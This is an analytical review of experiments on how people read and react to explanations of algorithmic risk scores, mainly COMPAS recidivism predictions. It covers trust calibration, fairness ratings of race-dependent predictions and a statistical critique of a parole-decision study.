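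*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found almost the reverse pattern in a different task, in which an AI solved problems for people. People who said they knew a problem were most accurate, at 80.0%, when they saw only the AI's solution. Those who said they had no idea how to solve it did much better when they also saw the AI's reasoning or a summary of it.

The two findings are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on its content. The steps of a solution can teach readers how to solve the problem and give them something to check. A list of a defendant's age and convictions repeats what is already in the profile, so readers can get more from it only by drawing on their prior beliefs. On this reading, familiarity helps with explanations of recidivism scores because the explanations contain so little information.

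### Reading a table of the model's errors

People might need to know how often a model is wrong before they can decide when to trust individual scores. Researchers usually present this in a confusion matrix, a table that counts true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied whether laypeople could read such tables, using COMPAS scores from the ProPublica data. Like ProPublica, they counted medium scores as high risk.

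The researchers first interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 others. All seven interviewees and 98% of survey participants had trouble with the terms. One interviewee wondered whether "positive" meant that the defendant was high risk or had reoffended. In the survey, 54% could not tell in which direction to read the table, and 45% confused a total with one of its parts, such as all positives with true positives. Only 9.8% had difficulty comparing the quantities.

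The researchers then designed four alternatives to the standard table. One kept the table but replaced technical terms with descriptions such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended". The others used these descriptions in a tree diagram, a flow chart or a bar chart. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, 483 people each saw either the standard table or one of the alternatives and answered 11 questions about two groups of defendants.

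Replacing the terms significantly improved people's answers and made the table seem easier to understand. Among the diagrams, flow charts helped people most in answering the questions, probably because their arrows showed which way to read.

In two of the questions, participants had to say what percentage of people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label, and what percentage of people with a high-risk label did not reoffend. ProPublica based its criticism of COMPAS on the first percentage, and Northpointe based its defence on figures like the second. Readers need to be able to tell the two percentages apart to follow the dispute, however well an article presents the numbers.

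Shen and colleagues did not ask participants to judge defendants, so the experiment can't show whether a clearer table improves how people rely on the model. A clearer table could help people decide how much to trust the model in general. If they learn that a third of its predictions are wrong, they can stop treating it as nearly infallible, but they can't tell from the table which predictions are wrong.

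### Changing the model and watching the errors

In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) let people adjust a recidivism model and see how its errors changed. One control set how high a risk had to be before the model predicted reoffending. Raising this threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Another let them move between models that made fewer errors overall and models whose errors fell more equally on two groups, such as Black and white defendants.

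The second trade-off can be large. In one set of models, reducing the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 errors to 21 raised total errors by nearly a third, from 1,253 to 1,651. Yu and colleagues measured disparity as the difference between the groups in false positives or in false negatives, whichever was larger. They included only models for which no alternative was better on both total errors and disparity.

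The analysis covered 286 people from Mechanical Turk. Some used an interface with an error table, others used one that gave the same information in sentences, and a comparison group answered the questions without an interface.

| Share of questions answered correctly | No interface | Error table | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Trade-offs | 36.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% |

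Both interfaces significantly improved answers about trade-offs, and they did not differ significantly from each other. People's ratings of their own understanding barely changed, so a researcher relying on self-reports would have missed the benefit. Those without an interface rated their understanding at 5.3 out of 7, although they answered little more than a third of the trade-off questions correctly.

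People who understood the trade-offs still made different choices. When they could trade false positives against false negatives, 29.4% chose the middle setting, which minimised total errors, and more of the others reduced false negatives than false positives. When the trade-off was between disparity and errors, 21.8% chose the model with the least disparity and 16.8% chose the one with the fewest errors.

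After using the interfaces, 22.3% of participants said they trusted the predictions more and 25.1% said they trusted them less. These changes nearly cancel out, so averaging the ratings would make it look as if the interfaces had no effect on trust. Some of the change came from answering questions about the model, since 30% of the comparison group also changed their ratings.

People reacted differently to the same information. One participant gained trust because "an accuracy of around 70% is fairly good", while another lost trust because the error rate seemed large. Both changes could be improvements, since someone who had expected 95% accuracy should trust the model less on learning the true figure, and someone who had expected coin-toss accuracy should trust it more. Yu and colleagues measured trust before and after people saw the information, but without data on what people had expected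 or how much they relied on individual predictions, the ratings can't show whether trust became more accurate.

### Do people read the explanations?

All these efforts depend on people paying attention to what they are shown. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had assumed that people do until they examined their data. In their study, published in August 2025, participants on Prolific predicted whether Portuguese university students would complete their degrees or drop out, supposedly so that a university could help those who needed it.

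The analysis covered 283 people, who each judged 15 students. For each student, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or one that showed which facts had influenced the suggestion, using coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a text.

Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers had also hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

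That figure probably exaggerates how often people ignore explanations. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so they had little reason to read further. Across the study, people took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They were also trying to do the task well. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and those who answered quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer.

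When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which suggests their trust was somewhat calibrated. But text explanations could persuade people, especially those with no experience of AI, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
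| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences in the last two rows statistically. Comparisons between formats are also uncertain because the researchers collected the data in two rounds. The groups with no explanation or with highlighting saw suggestions the researchers had chosen by hand, while the groups with texts or bar charts saw suggestions from a trained model. The two sets of suggestions were equally accurate overall, but they may have been wrong about different students.

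The study suggests that when an explanation has no measurable effect in a COMPAS experiment, the cause may be that few participants read it, rather than that its content is useless. Comparing average accuracy can't distinguish between these causes. When few people read an explanation, any benefit to those who do is also harder to detect. If only a quarter of participants read the explanation and only they gain four percentage points in accuracy, the average gain is one point, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many participants as detecting a gain of four points.

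Spillner and colleagues' participants, who predicted student dropout, spent the least time reading explanations when they already agreed with the model's prediction. Participants in COMPAS experiments may behave the same way, since they do similar work for similar pay. Their own answers often match the model's, so many of the explanations they see are for predictions they already agree with. People might read more carefully, though, when a defendant's freedom seems to be at stake.

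Ignoring an explanation can be sensible. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and reports situations in which explanations made them less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. On the Broward records, reading a list of familiar facts takes effort and rarely reveals an error, so people gain little from it.

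Researchers can look separately at cases where the model contradicts a participant's first answer, and can record how long people spend on each explanation. They can also use quiz questions to make participants read the explanations, as Liu, Lai and Tan did. A quiz makes it easier to test whether an explanation's content is useful, but the result applies to people who have studied the explanation and may not predict what happens when an official with many cases can skip it.

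## Which explanations make a prediction seem fair or unfair?

In the main experiment on this question, people rated predictions as much less fair when the defendant's race had determined them. Explanations of the individual prediction seemed to reveal these cases better than descriptions of the whole model, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Other studies suggest that people's views about which facts a model should be allowed to use matter at least as much as the format of the explanation.

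### Why a low rating can be a good result

If race has decided a prediction, a good explanation should make people notice and rate the prediction as less fair. A company selling a risk tool would probably welcome an explanation that makes every prediction seem fair, but such an explanation wouldn't help anyone find unfair predictions.

In the invented example below, people read one of two explanations and rate predictions from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair).

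| Average rating | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that race did not affect | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Predictions that race decided | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Both kinds together | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Difference between the two kinds | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Explanation A gets the higher average fairness rating, but its readers hardly noticed when race had decided a prediction, while readers of explanation B did. The difference in ratings between predictions that race decided and those it didn't is therefore more informative than the average, just as calibrated trust is more informative than trust.

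Researchers can use this test only if they know which predictions are unfair. Ibrahim and colleagues compared fairness ratings with the model's gap in false positive rates, which participants could not see. Dodge and colleagues chose a problem that can appear in a single case.

### Predictions that depend on race

Dodge and colleagues trained their model twice, once on the raw Broward records and once on records processed to reduce racial bias. Being Black added 0.177 to a defendant's total in the first version and subtracted 0.036 in the second.

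Logistic regression converts the total into a predicted risk:

Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose a white defendant has a total of −0.1. The risk is 47.5%, so the raw model predicts no reoffending. A Black defendant who is otherwise identical has a total of 0.077 and a risk of 51.9%, so the model predicts reoffending. Race can reverse the prediction in this way only when the white defendant's risk is between 45.6% and 50%, which puts the Black defendant's between 50% and 54.4%. This fits the researchers' finding that the raw model was never more than 54% confident in a prediction that race could reverse.

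The 1,056 test defendants included 23 such cases. Dodge and colleagues call this "disparate impact", but that term usually refers to different outcomes for whole groups, so "race-dependent" is clearer here. The 23 cases contained eight distinct profiles. Each participant judged two of these eight and four of 16 other profiles, in random order.

The 160 participants, all from Mechanical Turk, read that the software would help a judge make bail decisions. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of the eight combinations of model and explanation format. Each participant saw only one model and one format, but both kinds of case.

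One of the paper's examples is Iliana, a Black woman aged 18 to 29 with a misdemeanour charge, no prior convictions and a juvenile record. The raw model predicted that she would reoffend. The table shows how the researchers' programs generated each explanation and gives a shortened version of its content.

| Format (and the researchers' name for it) | How the program made it | What it showed for Iliana |
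|---|---|---|
| Global feature list ("input influence") | Turned each of the model's weights into plus or minus signs, on a scale with 11 levels | African-American: +. Caucasian: 0. Aged 18–29: ++++. Aged 30–39: + |
| Group statistics ("demographic") | Calculated how many people in each category of the training records had the predicted outcome | Reoffended: 55% of African-American and 40% of Caucasian defendants; 58% of those aged 18–29 and 49% of those aged 30–39 |
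| Counterfactual ("sensitivity") | Changed one fact at a time until the prediction reversed | She would have had the opposite prediction if she had been Caucasian, or if she had been older than 39 |
| Similar cases ("case-based") | Found training records with the same profile, or the nearest record if none matched | Of 10 people identical to Iliana, 6 reoffended |

The feature list and the group statistics are global explanations, while the counterfactual and the similar cases are local. The counterfactual is the only one that makes it explicit that race decided the prediction. Someone reading the feature list would have to work out that a single plus sign was enough to change the prediction. The similar cases show that the prediction was close, but not why.

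The example is not entirely consistent. If losing the one plus sign for race reverses the prediction, then an age of 30 to 39 should be enough to reverse it too, since that would reduce the plus signs for age from four to one. The researchers note that they adjusted the example for brevity.

### What lowered the ratings

Dodge and colleagues called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.05 and marginal if it was between 0.05 and 0.10.

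| Result | p-value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People rated race-dependent predictions as less fair | < 0.001 | Significant |
| People rated the bias-reduced model's predictions as fairer | 0.03 | Significant |
| The drop for race-dependent predictions varied with the format | 0.07 | Marginal |
| The drop was larger with counterfactuals than with feature lists | 0.02 | Significant |
| The drop was larger with counterfactuals than with group statistics | 0.07 | Marginal |
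| The drop was larger with similar cases than with feature lists | 0.07 | Marginal |

The result for race-dependent predictions is by far the strongest, partly because all 160 people rated both kinds of case. This let the researchers compare ratings from the same person, which removes differences in how generously people rate.

Participants may not always have been reacting to race, however, because every race-dependent case was also a close call. Someone who learns that only six of ten identical people reoffended may consider the prediction unfair because the evidence is weak. Participants had also just made their own predictions and probably disagreed with the software more often about close calls, which may have made its predictions seem unfair. Researchers could separate these reactions from reactions to race by including close calls decided by another fact, such as a juvenile record.

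The evidence that local explanations work better is weaker. The overall test for differences between formats was only marginal. Four formats make six pairs, and a common correction for six tests would require a p-value below 0.008, which none of the comparisons reached. With 40 people per format, a comparison of two formats could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. With two groups of 20, the difference would have to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

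A local explanation can also reveal the problem only to someone who sees an affected case. The researchers chose the cases so that changing the defendant's race would reverse the prediction in a third of them, but this was true of only about 2% of the test defendants. Someone who read counterfactuals for six randomly chosen defendants would have roughly a one in eight chance of seeing one that named race. The global feature list always included race but didn't show how much it mattered for a particular defendant. Someone auditing a model could therefore start with the global list and then search for individual predictions that race reverses.

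### People who accept race as a factor

After judging the cases, participants rated the use of race in criminal risk prediction on scales such as "unethical" to "ethical". About a third (33.1%) considered it fair or were neutral.

People's reactions to counterfactuals seemed to depend on whether they thought using race was unfair. Those who did gave much lower fairness ratings when they read that a defendant of another race would have had the opposite prediction. The other participants' ratings did not fall in this way, nor did these participants rate the raw model as less fair than the bias-reduced one.

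This pattern is plausible, since the counterfactual only states a fact and readers must decide for themselves what is wrong with it. But the statistical support for it is fragile. Dodge and colleagues expected counterfactuals to be best at exposing race-dependent cases from the raw model, but their original analysis showed no sign of this (p = 0.66). The effect became significant (p = 0.03) only after they added people's attitudes to the analysis. They report p = 0.05 for the influence of attitudes to race on this pattern, but their test statistic corresponds to a value slightly above 0.05, which is marginal by their own rule. They also began with many possible interactions and dropped those that were not significant, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger than they are.

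The groups are also small. A third of the 160 participants is about 53 people, or six or seven in each of the eight conditions, so the finding that people who accept the use of race did not object to the raw model's counterfactuals rests on about seven participants. The researchers measured attitudes at the end, so reading the explanations may have changed some people's opinions about race.

People who favoured using machine learning in decisions gave higher fairness ratings overall (p < 0.001). They also seemed to find global explanations, which describe the model in general terms, particularly reassuring, although the overall test of this was marginal (p = 0.07). Such explanations may mostly reassure people who already trusted the model.

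### The same formats outside criminal justice

Dodge and colleagues borrowed their four explanation formats from Binns and colleagues, who had written explanations by hand for fictional people who had received bad news. In one case, an insurer refuses its cheapest price to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver. The similar-case explanation describes Claire, a 38-year-old customer with much the same driving habits who had an accident within a year.

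Two online experiments gave different results. In one, 325 people saw either a single explanation format throughout or no explanation. Format had little effect on their ratings and significantly affected the perceived fairness of the process only for loans (p = 0.046). In the other, 65 people saw all four formats applied to the same person, as though four lenders or insurers had each turned that person down. Here, format affected ratings of the process in both scenarios. Explanations using similar cases received the lowest ratings, especially compared with counterfactuals.

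People may need to compare formats before the format affects their sense of fairness. This would help explain why Dodge and colleagues, who showed each person one format, found only weak differences between formats but a large one between the cases being judged. Explanations based on similar cases also got the lowest ratings in their experiment, though the differences from feature lists (p = 0.06) and group statistics (p = 0.08) were only marginally significant.

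"Similar cases" meant different things in the two studies. Binns and colleagues described one similar person, and an interviewee objected that one employee's failure did not mean another would fail. Dodge and colleagues usually gave the share of identical people who had reoffended. That share partly answers the objection, but it also shows how often the prediction would be wrong.

Counterfactuals had almost opposite effects in the two studies, because their effect depends on which fact they change. Some of the 19 people whom Binns and colleagues interviewed considered a refusal fairer when the explanation included a way to change it, such as earning another £2,000 a year. But a defendant can't act on being told that a white person would have received a different prediction.

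The interviews also revealed objections that no explanation format could remove. One person complained that the software was "reducing a human being to a percentage", and others rejected any judgment based on what similar people had done. In the online data, people's ratings of the process were closely related to whether they thought the outcome was deserved (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match). When participants in a COMPAS experiment rate how the software made its prediction, they may therefore partly be rating the prediction itself.

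### Which facts people think a tool may use

Binns and colleagues suggest that format made so little difference because people already had firm opinions about the facts a model used. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) measured such opinions for COMPAS by asking 576 people whether it was fair to use ten kinds of information from its questionnaire when deciding on bail. They recruited 196 people from Mechanical Turk and 380 from a sample chosen to resemble the US population. The table gives the Mechanical Turk results and leaves out neutral answers.

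| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
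| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Participants read in the survey that the program took each of these into account. But if the risk score uses only six inputs, as equivant states, some of the information people rejected may never have affected it.

To find out why people accepted some facts and rejected others, the researchers asked them to rate eight properties of each fact from 1 to 7. For each property, the researchers then estimated how much each extra point multiplied the odds of someone calling the fact fair. A figure above 1 means that a higher rating on that property made people more likely to accept the fact.

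| Property | Change in odds per point |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| It can cause the person to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| It can be assessed reliably | × 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |
| It is private | × 0.95 |
| Using it can harm protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
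| Using it can create a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

Relevance had by far the largest effect. Each additional point in a fact's relevance rating multiplied the odds that someone would call its use fair by 2.47. If someone who rated a fact's relevance at 3 had a 30% chance of calling its use fair, a rating of 5 would raise that chance to 72%, with everything else unchanged.

The two properties most closely linked to discrimination had no significant effect. Race was not among the ten facts, so this doesn't show that people are indifferent to discrimination. People also disagreed widely about which facts could result from belonging to a protected group, and which could harm such groups.

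Participants seemed to differ more about the facts than about moral principles. Two people might agree, for example, that a court should ignore irrelevant information but disagree about whether school grades are relevant to bail. A single formula that used only the eight ratings correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk judgments, while always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hope that better evidence about such questions could reduce disagreement.

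That hope depends on people first deciding whether a fact is relevant and then whether its use is fair. Some may instead dislike the use of school grades and call them irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed how people rated the properties, but people's private opinions about fairness could still have shaped those ratings.

These results help show why explanations can lower fairness ratings without exposing any error. People may object when they learn that a tool considers a defendant's friends, even if that information makes the predictions more accurate. The simple models in these studies avoid much of this problem because they rely heavily on charges and criminal history, which almost everyone accepts.

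### Text and scatterplots

Presentation can affect which facts people accept as a basis for predictions, even when the data are the same. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 people on Prolific and analysed the answers of 75. Participants decided whether an algorithm should use certain facts to predict reoffending, with data from the COMPAS dataset, or to predict loan repayment. Half saw the data as a scatterplot and half as a short text summarising them in three categories.

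Overall, people were more likely to include a fact when they saw text, but this was not true of age. The table shows the approximate effect of text for each kind of fact, calculated by adding up the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model. A value of 1 means no effect, and higher values mean that text made people more likely to include the fact.

| Fact | Change in odds with text, lending | Change in odds with text, reoffending |
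|---|---|---|
| Age | × 0.4 | × 0.9 |
| Loan amount or prior convictions | × 2.2 | × 4.4 |

The difference between age and the other facts was significant, but the difference between lending and reoffending was not. So for reoffending, text seems to have made people more willing to use prior convictions but to have hardly affected their willingness to use age.

van Berkel and colleagues suggest that scatterplots made differences between groups more visible. Confusion is another possibility. People were least confident when they saw scatterplots that separated the data by outcome, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult" to decipher. Someone who can't read a chart may leave the fact out to be safe.

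The researchers describe these results as effects on perceived fairness, but they tested how the formats affected votes to include or exclude a fact. Participants also rated how fair it was to use each fact, on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings agreed closely with the votes, averaging 77 for facts people included and 25 for facts they excluded, so the formats probably affected fairness ratings in the same way.

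### Choosing between imperfect models

An explanation might also report how a model's results differ between groups, and people's reactions then depend on which differences they consider unfair. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 people on Mechanical Turk to choose between two models for deciding on bail. Each model treated Black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another. The researchers took some of the figures from the COMPAS dataset and invented the rest.

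| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% for one group, 53% for the other | 61% for both |
| Share of defendants granted bail | 65% and 41% | 53% for both |
| False positive rate (wrongly denied bail) | 45% and 24% | 35% for both |
| Race | The model uses it | The model does not use it |

When people were asked to choose between a model with equal false positive rates and one with equal accuracy, about 55% chose equal false positive rates, about 16% chose equal accuracy, and the rest were unsure. The result was similar whether the unequal figures disadvantaged Black or white defendants. Harrison and colleagues suggest that this preference may help explain the controversy over COMPAS, which had unequal false positive rates.

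The choice participants faced did not quite match the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Northpointe's standard was how often defendants with higher scores reoffended, not overall accuracy, and participants never compared that standard with equal false positive rates.

Most of the other choices produced no clear preference. People were also divided on using race, and their views may depend on what using it achieves. Harrison and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which roughly a fifth of people thought it fair to consider race when predicting reoffending, but 42% thought so if it made the predictions more accurate. In their own experiment, some participants accepted a model that used race because it was equally accurate for both groups. These results make it less surprising that a third of participants in Dodge and colleagues' experiment did not consider the use of race unfair.

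People also distinguished between bias and unfairness. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, 39% of participants rated at least one model as having little or no bias but also little or no fairness. One participant explained that wrongly denying bail to 35% of each group was unbiased, but that the error rate still seemed high. An explanation showing that a model treats groups equally may therefore convince people that it is unbiased but not that it is fair.

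People who rated a model as fair did not necessarily want courts to use it. The highest-rated model did not use race and granted bail to more Black defendants than white ones. Of the participants who saw it, 81% rated it mostly or completely fair, but only 44% preferred a model to a human judge. In eight of the 12 versions of the experiment, participants significantly preferred the judge. Their most common reason was that a judge can consider each case individually.

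### Differences between participants

Fairness ratings may depend on who gives them. In the study by van Berkel and colleagues, women gave an average rating of 53 out of 100 and men gave 65, and people with more education gave lower ratings. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers seem to have counted each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

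Larger samples did not show the same differences. Dodge and colleagues found no significant effect of gender among their 160 participants, and Harrison and colleagues found none for gender or education among 502. Republicans in Harrison and colleagues' study rated the models as somewhat fairer than Democrats did. Van Berkel and colleagues asked about individual facts, while the other two studies asked about predictions or whole models, so a gender difference could exist for one kind of question and not another.

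Most of this research also comes from the United States, which accounted for 23 of the 39 studies reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). In Dodge and colleagues' study, 79% of participants described themselves as white. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, 76% did, which left too few others to test whether people react differently when a model disadvantages their own group. The ratings therefore come mainly from people whom the raw model's use of race would have favoured.

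## Do explanations make people's own decisions fairer?

In one experiment with COMPAS profiles, people appeared to treat Black and white parole candidates more equally when they saw a chart warning of the AI's bias. But the experiment's measure of unfairness shrinks as people make more decisions, and participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as without help, so chance alone could have produced the result. In experiments on other tasks, explanations mostly changed which mistakes people made or led them to accept more of a model's bias.

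### Rating a model and treating people fairly

Dodge and colleagues asked people how fair a model's predictions were. Someone can judge that well and still treat defendants unequally, so researchers have to compare people's own decisions to find out whether those are fair.

An explanation can change people's ratings and decisions without helping them find mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), people guessed from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, whose errors followed gender stereotypes. One group saw explanations highlighting gendered words, another saw explanations highlighting words relevant to the job, and a third saw no explanations.

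People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI as less fair. They also overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, according to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*. But no group was better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The gap in error rates between men and women still narrowed with gendered words, because people tended to overrule stereotypical recommendations, and widened with job-related words.

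In an invented example of how this can happen, an AI judges 50 female professors and 50 female teachers. It mistakes 20 of the professors (40%) for teachers and 5 of the teachers for professors. It mistakes only 10% of male professors for teachers, so the gap in error rates between female and male professors is 30 points. A participant who suspects bias randomly picks a fifth of the 65 women labelled "teacher" and changes their label to "professor". This corrects 4 professors and mislabels 9 teachers. The gap falls to 22 points, but the number of errors about women rises from 25 to 30.

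A smaller racial gap can mean either that people recognised the AI's mistakes or that they added their own. On the Broward County records, none of the explanations that Ibrahim and colleagues tested significantly reduced the racial gap in participants' false positive rates.

### The parole experiment

Daish and colleagues reported a more hopeful result. They recruited 48 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each person decided whether to grant parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's bias. The order varied between participants.

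In the original records, Black defendants were rearrested at a higher rate, so a participant who judges everyone by the same standard can still produce unequal results. Daish and colleagues removed this difference by copying profiles across race and sex. In one example, a 39-year-old white woman was charged with battery, had no earlier crimes and was not rearrested. They gave the same charge, record and outcome to a white man, a Black woman and a Black man. They drew each copy's name and age at random from people of the same race and sex, and added a photograph to every profile.

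Every group then has the same rate of re-arrest, so Chouldechova's formula no longer implies a gap in error rates. But age is no longer related to reoffending in the copies, so they would mislead a participant who knows that younger people are re-arrested more often, which is true of the original records.

The researchers made up the recommendations, which were right half the time for every group, so following them could not improve accuracy. The chart showed how large the AI's racial bias was, which group it disadvantaged and how much each fact contributed to it, but the numbers were random. Half the charts showed high bias and half showed low bias. Participants watched a short video about the chart before using it. When tested, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

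The table gives the main results. Each gap is the average difference between groups in percentage points.

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy between the sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Racial gap in false positive rate | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
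| Agreement with the AI | | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Seven of the ten gaps the researchers tested, including both gaps in accuracy, differed significantly between conditions after correction for multiple tests. The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (p = 0.305), and it made the tool significantly harder to use.

The recommendations had some influence, but not much. Someone who ignored them would agree with them about half the time. Agreement of 59% is what we would expect if people adopted the recommendation in about 18% of cases and ignored it in the rest.

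According to the abstract, decisions made with the chart were significantly less biased than unaided decisions, but only marginally better than decisions made with recommendations and no chart. According to the conclusion, they were significantly fairer than both. The comparison with plain recommendations matters more because the recommendations were balanced by race, so following them some of the time would dilute a participant's own bias even without a chart.

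### How large a gap arises by chance

Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between each person's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, so that biases in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out. If half the participants favoured Black candidates and half favoured white ones by the same amount, the average difference would otherwise be zero even though everyone was biased.

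Without the minus sign, however, chance differences can't cancel out either. In the first condition, each participant judged four Black and four white candidates. Suppose a participant has no bias and is right 60% of the time for both races. The number of correct answers will usually differ between the races anyway:

| Difference in correct answers | Gap in accuracy | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
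| 0 | 0 points | 28% |
| 1 | 25 points | 44% |
| 2 | 50 points | 21% |
| 3 | 75 points | 6% |
| 4 | 100 points | 1% |

The average of these gaps, weighted by their chances, is 27 points. With more decisions, luck evens out and the expected gap shrinks. If *p* is a person's accuracy and *k* is the number of candidates of each race, then approximately:

Expected gap for an unbiased person = 0.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*)

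Exact calculations for the three conditions give gaps close to those that Daish and colleagues observed:

| | 8 decisions | 16 decisions | 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates of each race | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average gap expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Average racial gap observed | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Standard deviation expected by chance | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Standard deviation observed | 22 | 12 | 10 |

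Forty-eight unbiased people whose behaviour never changed would therefore appear to become much fairer across the three conditions. The observed gaps in the last two conditions are slightly smaller than chance predicts, probably in part because the researchers chose cases with the same mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders for both races. This removes some of the random variation that the simple calculation assumes.

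The gap between the sexes supports the same conclusion. It fell from 24.5 points to 11.0, almost exactly as the racial gap did, although the chart showed only racial bias and nobody had mentioned sex bias to participants. If the chart's content had caused the change, the effect should have been stronger for race. The number of decisions would affect both gaps equally, since participants judged equal numbers of men and women.

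This problem is well known in statistics. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common measures of the difference between groups are too high on average, especially when groups are small, and can show a disparity where none exists. Their remedy is to estimate how much variation chance would produce and subtract it. For two groups, the same idea gives:

Real squared gap = average squared gap − 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*

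Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the average squared gap is 0.119 for people alone, 0.042 with recommendations and 0.022 with the chart. Chance alone would produce 0.120, 0.060 and 0.030, so the gap is no larger than expected by chance in any condition.

That doesn't prove that the participants were unbiased. The first condition had only eight decisions from each of 48 people, so it could miss a typical real gap of 10 or even 20 points. The measure also responds weakly to real bias. If everyone were 10 points more accurate for one race, its expected average would rise only from 27 to 28 points with eight decisions, and from 14 to 16 with 32.

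Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran a Monte Carlo simulation before the study, which repeats an experiment many times with randomly generated data. They report that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect. They describe the simulation in two sentences and don't say which measure they used. If they used accuracy, or gaps with the minus sign kept, they would rightly have found no effect, because the averages of those measures don't depend on the number of decisions.

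With 48 unbiased people, the expected difference between the first and last conditions on the measure in the published results is 13 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. A simple comparison of those two conditions would be statistically significant about 19 times in 20.

### An odd figure for parole denials

Daish and colleagues also found that the chart made participants' refusals more accurate. The share of refused candidates who had reoffended (the positive predictive value) averaged 45% when participants worked alone, 53% with recommendations and 63% with the chart.

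The 45% is hard to reconcile with the 60% accuracy. Half the candidates had reoffended, so about 50% of random denials would be correct, and someone with 60% accuracy must do better than that. For example, someone who denies parole to 50% of reoffenders and 30% of the others is 60% accurate, and 63% of their denials are correct. Someone who denies parole to all reoffenders and 80% of the others is also 60% accurate, and even then 56% of their denials are correct.

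The figure may be low because some participants rarely denied parole. If a participant denied nobody, the share is zero divided by zero, which software may record as 0%. This happens more often when participants make fewer decisions, and more often still if researchers calculate the share separately for each combination of race and sex before averaging.

That calculation gives the person in the first example an average of about 43% with eight decisions, 57% with 16 and 63% with 32. These figures are close to the published ones, even though the person's behaviour never changes. The paper doesn't explain how it treated participants with no denials, so this is only a possible explanation. Until the researchers clarify this, the improvement is weak evidence that the chart helped.

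### When the recommendations are biased

Daish and colleagues could not test whether a chart helps people correct a biased model, because their recommendations treated all groups equally. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with loans in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They trained models to be biased against women, either directly through gender or indirectly through attendance at a women's college. In each round, participants judged five women and five men, and the model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time.

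Explanations that showed the influence of each fact helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less fair, even when they helped people notice the bias, because people accepted more of the model's biased predictions.

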